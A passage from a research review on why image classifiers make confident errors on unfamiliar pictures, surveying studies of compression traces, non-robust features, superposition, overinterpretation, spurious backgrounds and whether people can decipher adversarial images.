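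Cameras and image processing are a particularly good source of coherence because they affect the whole picture in the same way. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of both in the features of 47 networks. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these features how they had processed each picture. For image-text models, it could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression, the usual method for shrinking photograph files, with more than 80% accuracy. It could also identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time with 95% of each photograph hidden, compared with 11% by chance.

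These traces can change what a network treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each photograph as a query to search for its partner. One model found the partner almost every time when the other photographs in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. A shared camera type could make the model treat a photograph of something else as more similar to the query than the partner was.

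Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to the training data. Photographs of different subjects tend to differ in camera settings and compression. In a large collection of captioned photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can lower its training loss by learning such associations.

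To test this, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 compression settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of pictures that got their class's setting, and gave the rest a random one. When all the settings were random, the networks' features predicted how a picture was compressed only slightly better than chance. As the share grew, the features predicted it more accurately. The networks also became less accurate on the original test pictures, but more accurate on test pictures compressed the same way as the training pictures.

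This is more direct evidence for patterns people cannot see than the relabelling experiments, because it involves no adversarial changes and the traces come from ordinary image processing. A photograph of a bicycle could be compressed in the way typical of one known class, and so contain that class's compression traces throughout.

However, the natural association between class and compression is weak. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in its larger version. Compression traces also became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but easier to detect in those of a network trained with a strong artificial association. Compression alone is therefore unlikely to make an ordinary ImageNet network nearly certain of a class, though it could add to other evidence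 for that class.

### The closest tests on unfamiliar pictures

A literature search found no study that takes natural pictures from an unfamiliar source, isolates the patterns in them that people cannot see, and measures how those patterns affect a classifier's confidence. The closest studies measured accuracy on known classes shown in new forms.

Stojnić and colleagues made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to camera and processing traces by adding colour changes, blur and conversion to grey during training. The network's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on distorted ImageNet pictures, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic versions of ImageNet objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains are hard to interpret because training on grey pictures could help with sketches for reasons unrelated to these traces.

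A second, more specific method leaves the trained network unchanged and adds one layer that makes compression harder to infer from the features while otherwise keeping them similar. This improved accuracy on the same three collections in many cases, especially for the networks most sensitive to the traces, though it sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Imperceptible traces thus probably cause some errors on unfamiliar pictures, but these accuracy results don't show whether the networks made those errors with high confidence.

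Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with artificial distortions such as blur, noise and compression. Adversarial training had made some of the networks rely mainly on robust features, and these did better than ordinary networks on four of the five collections. Their accuracy on distorted tissue slides was 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary networks, and on distorted retinal scans it was 60.9%, compared with 27.7%. On undistorted images they were less accurate than ordinary networks, scoring 76.1% on tissue slides, compared with 88.6%.

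The accuracy of the networks trained only on non-robust features fell to just above chance under distortion on most of the collections. The distortion might create patterns that favour the wrong class, which would produce confident errors, or it might scramble the patterns so that their contributions cancel, which would produce wrong answers with low confidence. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so only a measurement of confidence could distinguish them. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) measured confidence and found it lower in adversarially trained networks, but such training may also change how a network uses visible features.

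## Whether those patterns belong to the data or to one network

The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that adversarial changes contain patterns that really predict the class. Such patterns would belong to the data, and any network trained on that data could learn them. But a network might also react to a small change because of an accident of its training. A pattern in the data could mislead many networks about unfamiliar pictures, while an accident of training would mislead only one.

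Replying to objections to the experiment in the journal Distill, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call the two possibilities "bugs" and "features". A network has a bug if it gives a large weight to a measurement that is useless on natural pictures, because an attacker can flip its answer by nudging that measurement. A second network trained on the nudged pictures would learn to rely on the same useless measurement and would fail on natural pictures. The networks trained on relabelled pictures did not fail, so at least some adversarial changes must involve useful features.

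### Visible evidence in the relabelled pictures

Goh measured how much of the relabelled networks' accuracy could come from robust features instead. He took ten robust features from a simple CIFAR-10 model, each a weighted sum of pixel values, and trained a classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those ten. The classifier scored 23.5% on real pictures when trained with random targets and 6.8% when trained with fixed targets, where chance is 10%.

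The full network reached 63.3% with random targets, so these ten features alone can account for about a quarter of its accuracy above chance. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result, not the CIFAR-10 one.) Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound because more complex robust features might explain more.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues explain how this leakage can happen. Suppose ear shape measures 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes any link between ears and labels, but the attack then raises the value by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". A new network can learn from this slight difference that higher values mean "cat", which is also true of real cats.

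With fixed targets, the visible evidence points to the wrong class. A shift of 0.1 is far too small to reverse it, which is consistent with Goh's below-chance score. Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that the fixed-target result is the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

### What a useful non-robust feature might be

In a second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among weighted sums of pixels. If a feature has weights a and an attack can change the picture by up to ε, the usefulness that remains is

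$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here ‖a‖_* is the farthest a change of size 1 can move the sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum normally varies across pictures. A feature is therefore fragile if an attack can move it far relative to that variation.

Goh calculated the usefulness and robustness of features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the pictures vary. Features that responded to fine detail were less robust but also less useful than the others. He found no features that were both useful and non-robust, so he created some by combining the features he had.

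One way to get a useful feature that an attack can reverse is to add up many weak ones. For example, 100 measurements might each have a usefulness of only 0.05 and be independent of the others within each class. Their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.45. If an attack can shift every measurement by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the sum's usefulness drops to −0.45. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

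The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, like the sum of ear shape and a useless measurement in the earlier example. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture. Networks trained with fixed targets would then associate the useful part with the wrong class and do badly on real pictures.

Weak features could still be fragments of things people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. To test this, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* trained networks on relabelled pictures and tested them on robustified ones. A network that had learned only artifacts of the dataset, unrelated to the visible object, should do no better than chance on that test. The table shows accuracy when the robustified pictures came from a network trained to resist changes of size 0.25.

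| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, robustified test | Nine ImageNet classes, ordinary test | Nine ImageNet classes, robustified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8% | 22.1% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| Fixed targets | 21.9% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 21.8% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The fixed-target networks are the better test, because leaked visible evidence would lower their accuracy. Their accuracy was about twice chance on ImageNet but only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that robust and non-robust features can be "entangled" in this way.

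Another explanation is possible, because *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that robustified training sets still contain non-robust features. If the robustified test pictures also contain them, a network could beat chance on those pictures without any entanglement.

The 2021 experiments also suggest that networks are less likely to share fragile features than robust ones. An ordinary network scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% on pictures rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features. One network might recognise dogs partly by the texture of the nose, and another by some other small detail. A pattern can therefore be in the data without every network learning it.

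### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to create adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design, each from different random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a small change that makes the first network choose the target class t. Nakkiran's version also requires the ten others to keep the correct class y. It minimises

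$$L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

where x′ is the altered picture, f is the attacked network and the f_i are the other ten. He then tested the examples on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with them. In the table, "pixel limit" means that each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and "total limit" means that the whole change could have a size of up to 2.5.

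| Attack | Fools attacked network | Fools new network | After relabelling: right class | After relabelling: next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, total limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples almost always fooled the network they were made to fool, but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on these examples learned from the visible content, so they labeled real dogs as the next class on the list. They learned almost nothing useful from the changes made to the images.

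Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They think the result strengthens their case, because networks also learned nothing from the changes that did not transfer between them. Wallace (2019) suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that one network might need only enough examples labelled by another to copy it. Engstrom and colleagues cite these pictures as evidence against that suggestion.

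They also argue that their relabelled networks relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones, which would be surprising if the attack had added only a trace of the target class. This part of their reply is less secure, because the result depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks, the networks again relied more on the non-robust features under the total limit, but they relied more on the visible ones under the pixel limit.

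He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no faint patterns. He generated all-black and all-white pictures with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even if an attack changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, a change of only 0.01 was enough to alter its classification of almost all test pictures. To fit the wrong labels, it had to classify nearly identical pictures differently. Stopping the training early avoided the problem.

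*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures Nakkiran's distinction by training four more copies of a network from different starting weights and comparing their average output before and after an attack. If the output changes as much as it would between real pictures of the two classes, the attack has probably altered features of the data. The paper calls an example an "adversarial bug" if the output barely changes. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a large share of successful attacks when the permitted change to the image was very small, while larger changes mostly altered features that the other copies also used.

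The random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training also affect the two kinds of example differently. After such a change, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The same check could be applied to a confident error on an unfamiliar picture. If the error disappears when the picture is slightly cropped, a quirk of the network is a more plausible cause. The check is imperfect, though, because the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, according to the paper.

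### Patterns that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods, not only when a network learns from class labels. They tested three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture.
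- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to a picture.

They first used networks trained with labels to make one set of pictures containing robust features and another containing non-robust ones. Then they used each method to train a network on each set and fitted a simple classifier to the network's features, this time using the labels. They divided the classifier's accuracy on real test pictures by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

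The reverse experiment gave similar results. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning, but 18.7% with labels and 10.1% with masked image modelling. Non-robust features from a diffusion model gave 31.1% with diffusion and 14.1% with labels. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

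Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, but the low ratios show only that these features are less generally useful than visible ones. They could still be in the data. A pattern can predict the class in real data and be of little use for filling in missing pixels. A method trained to do that without labels may discard the pattern, and the simple classifier fitted afterwards can't recover it.

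The boundary between methods isn't sharp either. Attacks computed with the full contrastive loss lowered a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that only pushed the network's features away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%.

Their other finding counts more directly against an explanation based on data alone. Ilyas and colleagues had made networks more robust by training them on robustified pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, one that could change each pixel by about 4 of 255 levels. Accuracy under attack was 3.5% for a network trained with labels and 0.2% for one trained by contrastive learning. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also found little robustness after such training, and attributes this to non-robust features left in the pictures.

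### Interference between stored features

Another explanation starts from how a network stores its features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and a layer with d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The cost is that activating one feature also slightly activates others. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, with length 1, the network reads feature j as

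$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where h is the layer's activations and the sum is the interference.

Interference is usually small because most features are inactive on any one picture. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. A picture that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.2 to the reading for "cat". An attack that activates all 100 at strength 0.05 adds 0.5, even though the picture contains no evidence of a cat.

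In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, the packing of many features into fewer numbers, causes adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active, since rarely active features are easier to pack together. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

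Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so the evidence for ResNet-18 comes from indirect measures. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack on an ordinary network raised the average number of active features in the last block from 126 to 351. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that untested confounding factors limit what such measures can show.

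Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. The most effective attack from class j to class k is then proportional to

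$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j),$$

where W_e is the table of weights leading into the narrow layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the two classes. Attacks found by ordinary search matched this prediction closely, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

They then changed which inputs tended to be active together and tested whether attacks on one network also fooled another trained from different starting weights. When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks transferred. Linking them in pairs raised this to 33%. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to be active together, 98% transferred, because the networks had all arranged their features in nearly the same way.

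This result complicates the argument from transfer. In the artificial task, the attack changes the inputs of unrelated classes without changing the correct answer. The error comes from how the network stores its features, but the structure of the data can lead every network to store them in similar ways. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks without adding real evidence for the target class. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

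The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict each attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The correlation rose again in networks without a narrow layer when strong weight decay squeezed their features into a few dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

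Superposition and non-robust features can both be part of the explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times larger. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training kept all 100 in two of the four settings. So a network may store faint patterns that are in the data, and storing them may also cause interference. But the task was reconstruction, not classification, and Elimadi made the weak features so faint that an attack could easily overwhelm them.

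### What each view predicts for unfamiliar pictures

If a confident error comes from a pattern in the data, independently trained networks should tend to make the same error with high confidence. If it comes from a quirk of one network, the others should give different answers or lower confidence. Suppose one of ten networks calls a picture of a bicycle "cat" with 0.99 confidence, while the other nine assign a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes. The average probability for "cat" is only 0.19.

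Earlier results support both answers. The ensembles of Ovadia and colleagues reduced overconfidence on distorted pictures, so part of that overconfidence must differ between networks. But many of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool one network also fooled a second, though those pictures came from a search.

Natural pictures would be a better test. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected unaltered ImageNet pictures that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. These made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the test pictures in their main comparison. They suspected that fine detail was misleading the ordinary network, so they transplanted that detail onto pictures the network had classified correctly. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. This is evidence against a pattern that makes the network answer "cat" wherever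 it appears, though the transplant could have destroyed a pattern that has to line up with the object's outline. Any two networks will disagree on some pictures, so fine detail may not have caused every error in the collection.

If several networks made the same confident error, that would not prove that an imperceptible pattern predicts the class. Networks that store their features in similar ways could share an error caused by interference, or the networks could all rely on something people can see. Disagreement would not rule out such a pattern either, because networks may learn different small patterns from the same data. Comparing training methods would help. If Li, Wang and colleagues are right, a confident error caused by a non-robust feature should often recur in other networks trained with labels, but less often in a classifier built on features learned without labels.

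## Cues that people can see but would not use

Independently trained networks may make the same confident error because they all respond to something visible, such as the blue sky behind an airplane. People see the sky too, but they wouldn't call something an airplane because of it. If cues like this cause most confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, there is little need to invoke patterns that people can't see.

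### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest part of a picture that keeps a network confident. They say that a network "overinterprets" a picture when it gives a confident answer based on pixels in which people can find nothing meaningful. Their search has three steps:

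1. Try blanking out each pixel in turn, by giving it the average value over all pictures, and find the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence the least.
2. Blank out that pixel for good, then repeat until no pixels remain.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until confidence reaches a threshold.

The threshold was 99% for CIFAR-10 and 90% for ImageNet. This search would take about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet picture with 89,401 pixels, so Carter and colleagues used a faster version that estimates the effect of all pixels at once and removes 100 at a time.

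On CIFAR-10, three network designs needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels, to reach the confidence threshold. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1%, or about 8,200 pixels. These averages cover only pictures that the network classified above the threshold to begin with. Poor calibration explains part of the result, but even after temperature scaling, a ResNet18 needed only 3.5% of the picture to reach 99% confidence.

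Carter and colleagues then asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to the pixels that the search had kept longest. People were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half, where chance was 10%. The ResNet18 classified pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels with 94.8% accuracy, almost the same as for whole pictures. All three network designs were slightly more confident on the reduced pictures than on the whole ones.

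A grey square with 51 coloured dots is itself an unfamiliar input, so the networks are giving confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, even though most of the answers are right. But Carter and colleagues found these inputs by searching. There are about 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 24 pixels out of 1,024, and when they kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, the networks' accuracy fell to chance.

### Whether the pixels predict the class

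To find out whether the pixels contain real evidence, Carter and colleagues reduced every training and test picture to 5% of its pixels, then trained and tested new networks on the reduced pictures. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Pixels kept in training and test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
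| 5%, chosen at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels are valid statistical signals in the dataset. However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the correct class. The search keeps the pixels that best support the first network's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time. A new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels remain, even if those pixels would reveal little about the object on their own. Carter and colleagues ran the search on the predicted class instead of the true label, but the choice of pixels could still reveal the prediction.

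One of their own results suggests that selecting the pixels added information. A ResNet20 reached 94.9% accuracy when trained on the twentieth of the pixels that a ResNet18 chose, and 92.5% when trained on whole pictures. The smaller input would be unlikely to give higher accuracy otherwise.

The random pixels don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that a few scattered pixels can predict the class. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy when trained and tested on a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.2% on whole pictures. But Carter and colleagues didn't show the random pixels to people, who might also recognise many of the objects.

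The chosen pixels are also largely specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified the pixel sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same whole pictures from different starting weights, reached only 25.8%. Much of the confidence in these sparse pictures may therefore come from quirks of the network used to choose the pixels. Ensembles needed larger sets, which Carter and colleagues attribute to the fact that the pixels must work for several networks at once.

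For an adversarially trained network, they also found sets that look meaningless to people, but they show only examples. If such sets are common, training a network to resist small changes does not stop it from overinterpreting pictures.

### Objects and backgrounds

In the ImageNet examples, many of the chosen pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they came from the sky. People can easily see these things in the whole picture. Cues like these could also mislead a network about a new picture, such as a photograph of a different round dish on a table.

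Across a thousand ImageNet pictures, the chosen pixels clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the locations depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search also tended to choose pixels near the edges, while the slower one often chose pixels nearer the centre.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, searched for small sets of pixels that are enough for a network to classify a picture, starting with large blocks and gradually refining them. They cite earlier tests in which these sets almost always overlapped the object as people had outlined it. Across 15 networks, the average set covered between 5% and 25% of the picture. The newer ConvNeXt and EVA networks needed the least, and older Inception networks the most.

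The two studies also report opposite results for misclassified pictures. Carter and colleagues found that these pictures had smaller sets of sufficient pixels than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, and took this as evidence that overinterpretation causes real errors. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified pictures in all 15 networks. For one ConvNeXt, the averages were 12.2% for wrong answers and 7.5% for right ones. The results may not conflict, because Kelly and colleagues' search required only that the network's answer stay the same, however low its confidence. Still, a small set of sufficient pixels is not yet a dependable sign of error.

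### Questions cut down to a word

When the input is text, people can see all of it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) kept removing the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tested models that answered questions about a paragraph, answered questions about a picture, or judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

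In one example, a paragraph described how the inventor Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When Feng and colleagues cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, they could cut questions about paragraphs and questions about pictures to 2.3 words each, and the second sentence of a pair to 1.5 words. Confidence rose on the picture questions and fell only slightly on the other two tasks.

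People did much worse on the shortened inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. Accuracy fell much less on sentence pairs whose right answer was "neither", from 55.4% to 52.7%. People also showed little preference between the shortened inputs and versions with words removed at random.

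The model still had the whole paragraph or picture, so "did" was not its only evidence. It may have picked the part of the paragraph that most often answers questions of this kind. People can see that cue and know about it, but they wouldn't consider it enough for 91% confidence.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which never teaches a model to be uncertain about meaningless inputs. To test a remedy, they continued training each model to maximise

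$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\bigl(f(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where x is an ordinary input with the right answer y, x̃ is a shortened input, and f gives the model's probabilities. H is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The paragraph questions now needed an average of 5.0 words, but the other two tasks improved by less than one word.

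### Textures, backgrounds and resemblance

Early research on visible cues in image classifiers focused on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested a ResNet-50 on a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and it labelled the picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. They concluded from many such pictures that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape.

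Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the added texture also filled the background and contained fragments of the second object's shape. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut pictures into a grid of small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. The strong form of the texture claim is therefore doubtful. Both studies tested pictures that contained known classes, so they provide little evidence about confidence on objects outside those classes.

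The evidence on backgrounds is more direct. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) describes a network that learns to associate water with waterbirds. The study tested networks on pictures with the familiar background but none of the known objects. Strengthening the link between background and label during training made these pictures much harder to detect as unfamiliar. Because the researchers controlled the strength of the link, this is good evidence that a visible cue can cause the problem. But detection also got worse for unfamiliar pictures without the background, which the cue alone can't explain.

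Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for misleading features that networks had learned from ImageNet. They showed that such a feature can be enough to make a network predict the associated class, and they collected pictures for testing whether any ImageNet classifier makes this mistake. Visible cues can therefore cause wrong labels on natural photographs, as uneven texture may have done in the network that estimated people's ages. But the pictures were chosen for these cues, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all confident errors the cues cause.

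*DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to fill this gap by studying unfamiliar pictures in general. It compared unfamiliar pictures that a network had assigned to the same class. The pictures that the network labelled with low confidence resembled those it labelled with high confidence more than they resembled real members of the class. This held for both a ResNet-50 and the image-text model CLIP.

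Wu and colleagues used this to correct overconfidence. Their method stores up to 20 uncertain pictures for each class as they arrive. When a new picture resembles the stored ones, the method lowers its logits for the classes on which those pictures scored highly. Added to an existing detector on a ResNet-50, it cut the average false positive rate from 22.8% to 16.3% across four collections of far unfamiliar pictures. Added to plain softmax confidence, it cut the rate from 75.9% to 70.6% on one collection of near unfamiliar pictures and from 84.5% to 74.5% on another.

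The resemblance does not show that visible cues cause the confidence. Wu and colleagues call it "visual similarity", but they measured it as the cosine between the network's own features for two pictures. Two pictures could score high because both show a lake, or because the same kind of camera left the same faint traces in both. Only people's judgements could establish that the pictures look alike.

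The comparison also lacks a useful control. Unfamiliar pictures from one collection may resemble each other whatever label the network gives them, because they share a source or all lack the features of the known classes. Comparing unfamiliar pictures that the network assigns to different classes would show how much of the resemblance depends on the label.

Based on earlier research, Wu and colleagues suggest shared backgrounds as one possible cause of confident errors on unfamiliar pictures. They also found that some unfamiliar pictures closely matched the written name of a class in CLIP's features, even though they looked clearly different from that class. Shared backgrounds would support an explanation based on visible cues, but the CLIP result does not. Their correction works without distinguishing between the two cases.

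### Guessing a network's answer

If people can guess which label a network gave to a strange picture, the picture must contain some visible hint of that label. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can do this, using 48 of the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. People saw each pattern with two labels, the network's own and one taken from another pattern. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

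In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of the people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. The result was similar when the researchers asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine. People also did better than chance with eight images that looked like television static.

Zhou and Firestone compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't seem to be one. People can make this distinction, whereas a classifier can't label an image as only resembling a bagel. On this view, the network and the person may respond to the same visible cue.

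Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that these results overstate the agreement. A participant who matched the network on two of 48 patterns counted as better than chance, and by the same method about 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with it. Average agreement was only about 10%, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions with 48 labels matched the network on half the patterns. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

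They also varied the labels that people could choose from. One pattern that the network called "volcano" contained a bright orange curve. The three other labels were either random or also fitted the curve ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"). Across ten patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random, but only 28.5% when those labels also fitted the pattern. Chance was 25%. The network had chosen its labels from a thousand classes with over 99% confidence.

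People could see a cue in these patterns but couldn't tell from it which of several classes to choose. The network may have treated the orange curve as much stronger evidence for a volcano than people do, or it may have used the curve together with finer details that people missed. People would make the same choices in either case, so this experiment can't show whether the network used only the visible cue or also an imperceptible pattern.

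In further experiments, Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by adjusting random pixels until a network classified them confidently, then asked people which of three images matched a given class. People performed at chance overall, and not significantly better on any single image. These images are better candidates for patterns that people can't see, though they could also reflect quirks of the network used to adjust them.

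The other experiment used 20 images that ten networks classified in the same way with high confidence, so the classifications were unlikely to be a quirk of one network. People again did better than chance with random labels but worse than chance with competing ones. With competing labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

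### Changes too faint to notice

The two groups disagree about why people can't decipher the faintest adversarial changes, such as those that made a network label the panda a "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a different way of recognising objects. Some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which anyone can see. They conclude that networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore". Their examples show that the limits of eyesight can't explain every difference between people and networks, but those limits could still explain why people miss very faint changes.

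Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether faint changes to images affect people. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, they changed one copy to make a group of networks more confident that it showed a cat, and the other to make them more confident that it showed a truck, though the photograph showed neither. People had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Both copies had the same main subject, so people could not use it to choose between them.

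People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy that the networks favoured. When each pixel could change by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, they did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the changes. The effect on people grew with larger changes, up to the maximum of 16 levels. It also depended on the question they were asked, so they weren't just picking the less distorted copy.

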